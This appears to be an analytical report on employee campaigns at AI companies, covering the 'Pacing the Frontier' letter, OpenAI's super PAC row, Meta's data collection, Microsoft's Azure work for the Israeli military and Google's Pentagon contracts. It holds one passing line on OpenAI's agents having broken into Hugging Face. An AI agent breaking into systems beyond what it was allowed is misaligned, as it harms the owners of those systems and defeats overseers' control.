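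The list included many of the people who run these companies. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. According to thezvi, xAI was conspicuously absent.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Anthropic noted that its chief executive had signed and that its research pointed to the same need. OpenAI said AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to control the pace, and that the company hoped to help the US government prepare for this.

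Staff signed at a much higher rate at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed the letter. Granovetter's threshold model would predict this, since signing there carried very little risk. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its rate might have been the highest even if he had not signed.

Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, even though their employers' leaders had also signed. Some may have wanted to avoid online harassment or visa trouble. The proportion was about twice as high for the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to let staff criticise them. Six of its 13 signatories were anonymous. That letter had far fewer signatories than the other, but the difference fits the idea that people withhold their names when a letter is aimed at their employer.

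The drafters worded the statement to attract as many names as possible. thezvi particularly admired that they asked for preparation rather than action, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and left out the worst dangers that many of them feared. People who disagreed about almost everything else could therefore sign. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on the website that humanity had to slow a deadly race to survive. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

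Executives had good reasons to welcome such a request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all held back. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. A government that could verify and enforce a slowdown everywhere would remove that disadvantage.

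The letter is weak evidence of staff power over companies because the signatories had asked their employers for nothing, and several of the employers agreed with them. A company can also learn little from such a list of names about who might leave. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed in July and resigned in protest in September, but nothing on the list distinguished Coxon from the colleagues who stayed.

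### What the letter led to

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress from New Jersey, responded within a week. He announced his support on 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and went further than the letter by calling for mandatory rules on AI.

The president did not take it up. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, reported almost no substantive response in Washington by mid-September. When a reporter asked Donald Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He worried that China might win the race. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that Congress was divided and had not acted either.

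Sanger and Volz also wrote that the signatories had called for the industry to slow down. The organisers had chosen their words to avoid that impression, but it still reached a national audience. By then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slowdown themselves, which must have made the two positions easy to confuse.

In the following weeks, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord encouraging companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, according to Amodei. The hotline is the closest thing so far to the international effort that the signatories requested, but it would let governments report accidents and gives them no way to slow anything. It is unclear whether the letter had much to do with either step, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Coxon's resignation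 had reached a huge audience, and the chief executives had been lobbying separately.

Congress may do more in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that it is still unclear what form any AI effort will take. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

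Anthropic has since chosen to slow down a little. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Its smaller research runs continued. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people AI systems should become.

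Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Staff who want a longer delay can cite the rise, but it is weak evidence of what one would cost, because the company had been on the stock market for only eleven days and new shares often move sharply.

The signatories can't take credit for the delay, since they hadn't asked for it and the man who ordered it had signed the letter himself. Their letter may have made the delay easier for him to explain.

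### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

OpenAI's staff had a more specific complaint, about political donations by Brockman and his wife Anna. In 2025 the couple gave $25m to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, and the group expected another $25m from them in the first quarter of 2026. A super PAC is an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates.

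Leading the Future had campaigned for a federal law to override state AI regulation and had spent millions of dollars opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. Some OpenAI employees saw Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said the money was personal.

In May, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain its relationship with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. One employee described the meeting as tense. Lehane had advised the group when it was starting up. Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a stricter one.

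Lovely reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for staff. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI stated that it had never donated to a super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, pointed out that staff could now show it to people who work in Congress.

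The statement left Brockman free to make the second payment, and staff continued to argue about it on Slack. They warned that the connection was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), which summarises the leaked messages. Ten days after the public statement, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" about how the group kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". This became public only when The New York Times reported it on 30 September.

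The messages are good evidence that staff influenced the decision. Brockman said he regretted the effect on his colleagues, and he told them of the decision himself. Staff had also raised the threat that hurts an AI company most, the loss of researchers to a particular rival. Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

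But Brockman seems to have had doubts already. The second $25m was due by the end of March, and it had not arrived when staff met Lehane in May. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Staff may have turned his hesitation into a decision, but they are much less likely to have changed his mind if he was determined to pay. His phrase "at this time" also left him free to donate later.

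Leading the Future could carry on without the money. It had raised nearly $76m by the middle of the year, and its other backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, according to an article reproduced by the Center for Political Accountability (2026). Some of OpenAI's staff pledged in July to give it over $200,000 between them. Others gave directly to candidates, including Bores. These gifts were tiny compared with Brockman's, though a politician may pay more attention to a donor who builds the technology.

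It is also unclear how far OpenAI had separated itself from the group. The head of Leading the Future's sister organisation told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his project's four funders, and later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. Lovely, who also writes the newsletter Obsolete, argued there that the company's statements had convinced its own employees but hardly anyone in Washington, where congressional offices still assumed that the group's wishes were OpenAI's.

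On this view, scarce researchers do have leverage, and executives respond by making sure that staff don't feel responsible for what happens. This harsh reading probably gives too little weight to the $25m that Brockman kept. But it does identify a weakness in demanding a statement, because a company can satisfy its staff with words more easily than it can change its behaviour.

### Meta's recording of work computers

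In May 2026 more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition asking the company to stop recording how staff used their work computers. Meta had begun collecting this data, including keystrokes and mouse movements, to train AI systems that can operate a computer as a person does.

The employees who opposed Meta's recording of their work made up roughly 2% of its workforce, similar to the share of Google's workforce that signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike those signatories, they opposed something their own leaders wanted. Good recordings of skilled office work are hard to buy, and Meta could collect them from tens of thousands of people it already paid. If Meta had stopped, it would have lost data but no customers, and it could have resumed at any time.

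The employees' grievance was unusual because they were being asked to help train systems that might later do their jobs. But most of them were not the scarce researchers Zuckerberg had recruited personally, and a petition is not much of a threat to a company that expects to need its signers less. It is hard to tell how much the petition changed the programme, so the case counts as neither a win nor a loss.

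### Microsoft, Azure and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees took far greater personal risks. In 2024 a group of current and former employees called No Azure for Apartheid began demanding that the company end all its work for the Israeli military and government. Azure is Microsoft's cloud-computing service, which rents out storage, computing power and AI tools.

Microsoft fired employees at each stage of the campaign. In October 2024 it fired two who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025, after two engineers interrupted its 50th-anniversary celebrations, it fired one and made the other, who had already resigned, leave at once. In May it fired an engineer who had shouted at Nadella during a conference speech.

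That month Microsoft also announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

Microsoft's position changed in August 2025, when The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation. They reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. The reporters had obtained leaked Microsoft documents and spoken to people inside the company. Microsoft ordered a new review, led by an outside law firm.

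Protesters then set up camp at the headquarters near Seattle, where police arrested 18 people, and a small group occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four more employees. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspapers' account. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military and did not rehire the people it had fired.

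The organisers could fairly say that nobody would have kept asking about Azure without them. Smith credited The Guardian, whose reporters had brought him facts that the company's first reviews had missed. Microsoft's terms of service already forbade the mass surveillance of civilians, so he could cut off one unit without conceding that the protesters were right about the other contracts.

The protests and the reporting happened in the same few weeks, so no one can say how the company would have responded to either alone. Between October 2024 and July 2025, when it faced protests without that evidence, it fired people and changed no contract that outsiders know of. The leaks behind the reporting seem to have been decisive, and some of them must have come from people with access to the company's records.

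Winning at one company also has limits. The Israeli unit that was cut off planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to The Guardian.

### Which demands succeeded

The table lists the demands in the OpenAI and Microsoft disputes separately because each company granted some of them. The narrower cut-off was a small part of what the Microsoft protesters demanded, and nobody at the company campaigned for it alone.

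| Case | Demand | Cost to the company | Reversible? | Leaders' own view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US government should back tools for slowing AI later | None now | Yes | Several executives signed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; the government has not built the tools |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Clarify the company's link with Leading the Future | Very low | Partly, since a public denial is awkward to withdraw | Already described the donation as personal | Public statement, which critics dispute |
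| OpenAI, June 2026 | End the president's support for the group | None; the money was his | Yes | Brockman already disliked some of its spending | No second $25m |
| Meta, May 2026 | Stop recording staff computer use | Loss of training data | Yes | Wanted the data | Unclear |
| Microsoft, 2024 to 2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | Contracts, and probably a political backlash | Hardly, once customers have moved | Opposed | Refused; protesters dismissed |
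| Microsoft, September 2025 | Stop storing mass surveillance data | One customer's use of some services | Partly | Its terms already banned it | Services cut off |

Companies granted demands that required little sacrifice and that their leaders could accept without changing their minds. Whether a company could later reverse the concession seems to matter less. Brockman can still write a cheque, but Microsoft could not easily have won back a military unit that had moved to Amazon. None of these campaigns got a company to give up a large source of revenue against its executives' wishes.

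The evidence for this is thin. *Pacing the Frontier* contained no demands on the companies, and the Meta case has no clear result, which leaves two disputes. In both, the demands cost little to grant and the leaders were sympathetic, so we can't tell which factor mattered. Separating them would require a case in which executives firmly opposed a cheap demand or privately favoured an expensive one. Much of what outsiders know about the leaders' views also comes from statements made under pressure, when a president about to give way has a strong incentive to say he had doubts all along.

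Reporters are also more likely to hear about a campaign when it is loud or somebody leaks its messages. Lists of protests would leave out a team that privately talked its director out of a bad contract, so staff may get easy demands granted far more often than these cases suggest.

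## Google and the Pentagon in 2018 and 2026: the same demand with opposite results

Google employees have twice asked the company to give up work for the Pentagon. In 2018 executives agreed not to renew a contract. In 2026 they signed a much broader one on the same day that more than 600 employees asked them not to. Because the employer, the customer and the demand were nearly the same both times, it is easier to see what had changed.

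### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used AI to help analysts sort through footage from the military's 1,100 drones. Google won a contract that September to build software that could detect and classify objects in the footage. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal its role by working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Gizmodo and The Intercept made the project public in March 2018.

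About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Pichai saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the contract. Google said the software would spare analysts tedious work and was meant to save lives. The signatories believed Google would share responsibility for the results with the military, and wrote that the company could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies", according to TechRepublic's *Google's AI pact with Pentagon sparks resignations, highlighting leadership disconnect*. About a dozen people resigned in May and told Gizmodo that managers had not been open about how they were making the decision. More than 700 academics also asked Google to end the contract.

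Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9m. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that Google's defence sales team expected $15m over the first 18 months and, as the programme grew, a budget of $250m a year. One of the team's managers, Aileen Black, also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently referring to JEDI, a contract worth $10bn over ten years.

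Some executives had worried about the project from the start. In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that a story about AI and weapons would be "red meat to the media" and could spoil the company's image. Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested Google announce it on its own terms, but the company never did.

On 1 June 2018, the day after The Intercept published those figures, Greene told her staff that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google therefore kept working on the project for nine more months, and it did not promise to give up other military contracts.

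A few days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, saying that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

This was a bigger concession than any in the open-letter campaigns at OpenAI and Microsoft. Google gave up a contract whose annual value its sales team expected to grow more than twentyfold. But it gave up only revenue it hoped to earn, and it could let the contract expire rather than break it.

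The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, so Google's staff had decided what their own company would do but had not kept AI out of drone warfare. By 2019 Maven had links to the defence start-up Anduril, according to The Intercept (2019). The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the software company Palantir now sells Maven, and that the US military has used it to select targets in the Iran conflict with help from Anthropic's Claude.

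### How Google dropped its pledge

Google made it harder for staff to repeat the protest. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, told Fortune that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that "it is harder to organize internally now."

The company also went back to selling to the military. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9bn Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts and set up a new body to oversee such work. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that Google took no decisive action.

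On 4 February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. According to Hassabis, the terms he obtained when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Yet after the 2025 change Hassabis told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that this can't be true.

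The new test was whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Staff can hold executives to a ban because anyone can see whether a project breaks it, but under the new test executives judge the benefits and harms themselves. Microsoft still had such a ban when it cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025. Google had dropped its ban that February, more than a year before its staff needed it.

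Google's military work then expanded quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an internal AI service that ran on Gemini. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's three million personnel to use on unclassified systems.

### Anthropic's limits and the campaign to recruit Jeff Dean

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop those limits by a 27 February deadline. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months, and Anthropic sued.

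More than 900 Google employees publicly called on their company to support Anthropic's limits by insisting on the same two restrictions. They did not ask it to refuse military work.

Alex Turner wanted to put pressure on executives directly. His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a staff campaign inside an AI company in unusual detail. It is one participant's account, written by someone angry about losing, and it leaves out some private conversations. But Turner gives dates and names, and The New York Times reported parts of the campaign while it was going on.

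The campaign began over immigration enforcement. In January, officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He decided against a mass petition because Google had already ignored a large one on the subject. He also thought executives would not care much if a hundred research engineers resigned. But he believed AI teams depended on a few people who were very hard to replace, so he might need to persuade only ten of them, or even one.

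Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who helped lead the Gemini project and had been the company's 30th employee. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge and had publicly condemned one of the January killings. Turner wrote to him, and Dean agreed to meet for lunch in March.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic, and Turner widened the campaign to military AI. On 26 February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel asking colleagues to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he wrote to them privately. Like the hearts that OpenAI's staff posted in 2023, these took little effort and helped an organiser find people who might do more. Within a day or two, more than 250 DeepMind employees had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.

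The organisers asked for a limit on surveillance of Americans only. Many signatories objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone, but the organisers left out this broader demand to improve their chances. Turner later regretted giving it up before any negotiation had started.

In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, along with 17 others from DeepMind. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protests. The signatures had revived their worry that it might back out again. The staff's victory in 2018 still gave them some leverage, but over the Pentagon rather than Google. It may even have encouraged Google to accept looser terms to reassure the Pentagon, although nobody involved has said so.

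Turner brought a 25-page proposal for contract limits to the lunch on 17 March. He had written it on his days off, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. It allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out targeting without human control. A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts and could delay one by up to ten days. Google's cloud division would hold two seats. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any such decision.

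Managers would keep the final decision but could not make it quietly. Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. The two senior staff never gave him an answer. Other senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" contract. He wrote them a memo arguing that it would, given how readily it had complied with the government before.

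### The April letter and the contract

On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on a classified network, so refusing all such work was the only way to be sure of avoiding harm. Turner signed the request, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. Google signed the contract that afternoon, and Turner learned of it shortly before midnight.

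The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters, which block certain requests, when the government asks.

Under the contract, the AI "is not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight", and the Pentagon should avoid both uses. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told The Information that this wording has no legal weight, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaking the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each target before a weapon fires.

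OpenAI said it had kept full control over its safety systems in its February agreement. Bullock thought OpenAI also had some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, though the company had published only part of the text. So Google, which signed two months later after a larger staff protest, seems to have obtained weaker terms.

Google called the contract an extension of an agreement from November and stressed that it was one of several suppliers. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended the deal the next day (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", meaning that its computers would send requests to a Google model and receive answers. Turner suspects that for classified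 work the model would run on servers inside the military's own network, where Google can't read the requests. His guess is reasonable because classified networks are isolated.

The letter went on gathering names and had about 1,000 by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher.

### Whether Dean could have stopped it

Turner believes Dean could have prevented the contract by telling Pichai that he would leave if Google signed it. Turner argues that losing Dean would have been a disaster for Gemini, and that Google might have cared more about Gemini than about angering President Trump. He also thinks one person would be more effective than a group. If several senior people threatened to resign, Pichai could offer a $15m retention bonus to those who were wavering, and the rest would lose confidence once a few accepted. The fourteen-person threat in the bargaining example has the same weakness.

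Dean's leverage was probably large compared with the price of the contract. Google has not disclosed that price, but in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200m each. When Google announced in August that Dean was leaving and Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind, Alphabet's shares fell by about 4%. A fall of that size would be worth more than $140bn at the spring's share price. If Dean's departure caused even a hundredth of it, investors valued losing him at several times the maximum value of one of those agreements.

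But Google risked more than the contract by refusing. The Pentagon had just shown that it would try to cut off a supplier that said no. Google sold far more to the government than Anthropic did, and it was also fighting the Justice Department over monopoly claims. If Pichai expected retaliation on that scale, he might have seen even Dean's departure as the smaller loss.

Some readers who replied to Turner's essay thought the outcome was out of Dean's hands. One argued that the administration would never leave its access to the best AI models to chance, and that the people Turner lobbied did not have the power he was asking them to use. A former Google employee found the result structurally predictable. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed limits, but says Google could then have walked away, as Anthropic did. He also thinks Google could have formed a common front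 with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier.

Another reader suggested that Google might do better to sign and then comply as slowly and badly as possible. Turner replied that the company had promised to adjust its filters on request, and that he could not think of a senior executive who would want to comply slowly.

Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. This assumes a threat would have won such limits, which is the point in dispute. Pichai might have signed the same contract even if Dean had made the threat, and no public evidence shows what Dean said to him.

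Dean left in August with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. According to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*, he told Wired that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up and that the idea had come together only in recent weeks. Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. Google then became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing power for at least a year. Google told Axios that Dean's exit had nothing to do with Hassabis's change of role (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

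Turner welcomed the move as Dean honouring the 2018 pledge, but conceded that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. Dean's own explanation and Google's investment make it unlikely that he left in protest. The episode still supports part of Turner's case, because Dean was evidently able to leave and Pichai was anxious to stop him. It doesn't show that Dean was willing to use that leverage over a contract.

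### Who resigned

Turner left on 9 June without another job. That month René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, also announced his resignation. In a farewell letter he objected to contracts for "any lawful purpose" with a government that, in his view, had repeatedly broken international law. He also criticised Google for abandoning its goal of carbon neutrality, as Paul reports in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*.

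Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, who in April had called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words", told the BBC that Google seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using its AI. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that he considered current models "not robust enough" for military use.

Sofia Liguori worked at DeepMind in London for three years, using AI to help electricity grids route power. She objected to Google's work for both the Israeli and American militaries. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, published by HR NEWS, reports that she stayed an extra year to organise, helped to run a demonstration outside the office in February, and used sick leave and holiday to stop working after the April contract. By the end she thought that petitions were not enough, and said, "We should have gone on strike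 this year." Some of her London colleagues were by then seeking union recognition, partly to restore the weapons pledge.

Google replied that it reviewed all government contracts under a consistent process, gave employees safe ways to raise concerns, and did not allow retaliation.

Only these four people are publicly known by name to have left over military work in 2026, though there may be others. About a dozen resigned within three months in 2018, when Google had fewer than half as many employees. The 2026 resignations were also easier to overlook. Nolan found that DeepMind was losing people to burnout, frustration at falling behind, and rivals whose shares might soon make them rich, and many of those who stayed had hardly noticed the Pentagon contract. An executive looking at the year's departures would have noticed problems with pay and morale long before any objection to military work.

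### Whether engineers should have a say over military use

The main argument against the protesters is that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how to use military technology, because voters can remove elected officials but not Google engineers. If a supplier kept a veto, its executives could withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation, and its next executives might have different politics. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the agreements with Google and seven other companies as support for the armed forces in "all lawful use cases". Hassabis has made the related argument that AI companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

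This is a strong argument against letting a company control operations after it has sold its product, but a much weaker one against letting it decline to sell. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and a company that turns down a contract does not overrule anyone. Turner similarly writes that a company that does not supply the military should not count as an opponent of the government. According to Turner's essay, the judge in Anthropic's case called the Pentagon's treatment of the company "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

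The argument also depends on the law being adequate. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. An "any lawful purpose" limit would permit that. Voters also can't judge uses that the government keeps secret. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that even Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Maven and met Google's engineers in 2017, has questioned whether the Pentagon is now adopting AI too fast to test it rigorously.

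These objections are better reasons for new laws than for a staff veto. Turner reaches a similar conclusion, that society can't rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and, eventually, legislation. But until Congress acts, the only limits beyond existing law are those that suppliers insist on, and Google did not obtain any that bind the Pentagon.

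### What changed between the two years

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $15m over 18 months, with $250m a year expected later | Undisclosed; the 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200m |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Over 600 at signing, about 1,000 a week later |
| Known resignations | About a dozen in three months | Four by name in six months |
| Rivals | Amazon and others had competed for the work | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
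| Government pressure | No public threat to Google | Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| Google's defence business | Trying to break into the market | Share of a $9bn cloud contract; Gemini on unclassified Pentagon systems |
| Secrecy | Contract hidden for six months, then leaked with a year left to run | Talks leaked for two months; signing unannounced; uses classified |

Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and about 190,000 at the start of 2026, so the proportion who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. This doesn't prove that fewer people objected, because some staff never heard about the letter with the old mailing lists gone, and others may not have signed because they expected to lose. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reports that the 2026 signatories mostly worked on Google's AI, so they should have been harder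 to replace than the average signatory in 2018. If scarce skills mattered most, they should have done better than expected for their numbers, but they did worse.

By 2026, Google's closest competitors had publicly accepted nearly the same terms. Executives could point to them and call the contract normal, and staff could not threaten to make Google look uniquely bad. Competition alone can't explain the difference, because Google knew in 2018 that Amazon wanted the Maven work and left the project anyway.

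Secrecy does not fully explain the different results either. Google concealed both contracts, and staff had more warning in 2026, when they knew about the negotiations two months before the signing. In 2018 they found out half a year after the signing, but the contract still had a year to run, and executives could give way by not renewing it. In 2026 staff were trying to prevent a signing and had no date to work towards.

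The government's punishment of Anthropic can't be why Google wanted military work, because Google had already won its share of the cloud contract in 2022, dropped its pledge in February 2025 and supplied Gemini to the Pentagon that December. The punishment may still explain why Google accepted such weak limits. A more general fear of the Trump administration could have started earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated that this fear led Google to drop the pledge, but said he had no inside information.

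Government pressure also left companies some choice. Anthropic refused despite a direct threat, and OpenAI seems to have obtained better terms than Google did. Anthropic's huge valuation in May showed that it could survive the punishment, although Pichai could not have known that in April.

The attitude of Google's leaders probably mattered a lot. In 2018 at least one senior executive feared the publicity, and the company had little defence business to protect. By 2026 it had spent years building that business and had removed the rule that stood in its way. Hinton has said that Brin, who with Page controls Alphabet's votes, disliked military uses of AI. Turner has the impression that Brin supported them by 2026. But the other factors in the table partly shaped the leaders' attitudes, and two cases are too few to show how much was due to money, politics or competition.

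The 2026 contract may also make future protests harder because it supplies a general model for purposes that Google may never learn. Maven was a system for a particular job, so employees could describe exactly what they objected to. According to Turner, Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review, so its reviewers can still turn down a specific weapons project. But the 2026 contract allows any lawful purpose, so the Pentagon doesn't have to submit specific projects to them.

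## Resigning in protest

Jeff Dean left Google more than three months after it signed the Pentagon contract. If Turner is right, Dean might have stopped the signing by threatening to leave in April.

A resignation can deprive the company of work, give outsiders new information, and remove an internal critic. The lost work hurts the executives, and the information may too if customers, recruits or regulators act on it, but losing a critic usually makes the executives' job easier.

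### Before and after

In the earlier bargaining example, the firm loses $15m when a researcher leaves. If she tells the chief executive in private that she will go unless the firm drops a plan, and he thinks there is a 60% chance she means it, dropping the plan saves the firm an expected $9m. He should drop it if the plan is worth less than that.

Once she has resigned, the firm has lost the $15m whatever it does next. Dropping the plan helps only if it stops others from following her. If her announcement raises one equally valuable colleague's chance of leaving by 20 percentage points, dropping the plan saves an expected $3m, which leaves her with a third of the leverage she had before she resigned.

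A resignation still works as a threat if the person is willing to reverse it. Jakub Pachocki and the other researchers who quit OpenAI on the night of Altman's dismissal in 2023 were prepared to return, so the board could still get them back.

Many people who resign in protest never threaten to quit first, and they have reasons not to. An employer who hears such a threat can take them off sensitive projects, offer them money, or fire them immediately. A threat also needs a demand that the employer can meet. A company can cancel a contract that an employee objects to, but no single company can slow down the whole industry.

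### Who is left

Resignations also change the makeup of the staff. Imagine a team of 100 in which 30 people object to how the company is run. After one dispute, 10 of them resign. The company hires 10 replacements, only one of whom shares the objection, since people who dislike the company's conduct tend not to apply. That leaves 21 objectors. If a third of those leave after the next dispute and the company replaces them in the same way, about 15 remain. The number of objectors has halved, although nobody changed their mind and the company fired no one.

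Resignations may weaken later protests more than losing the same number of other employees would, because the people who resign first are probably also those who would have signed a letter first. In Granovetter's terms, they have the lowest thresholds. A colleague who would join a protest once 20 others had joined could have done so before the first dispute, but after the second, too few people with lower thresholds would remain to reach 20.

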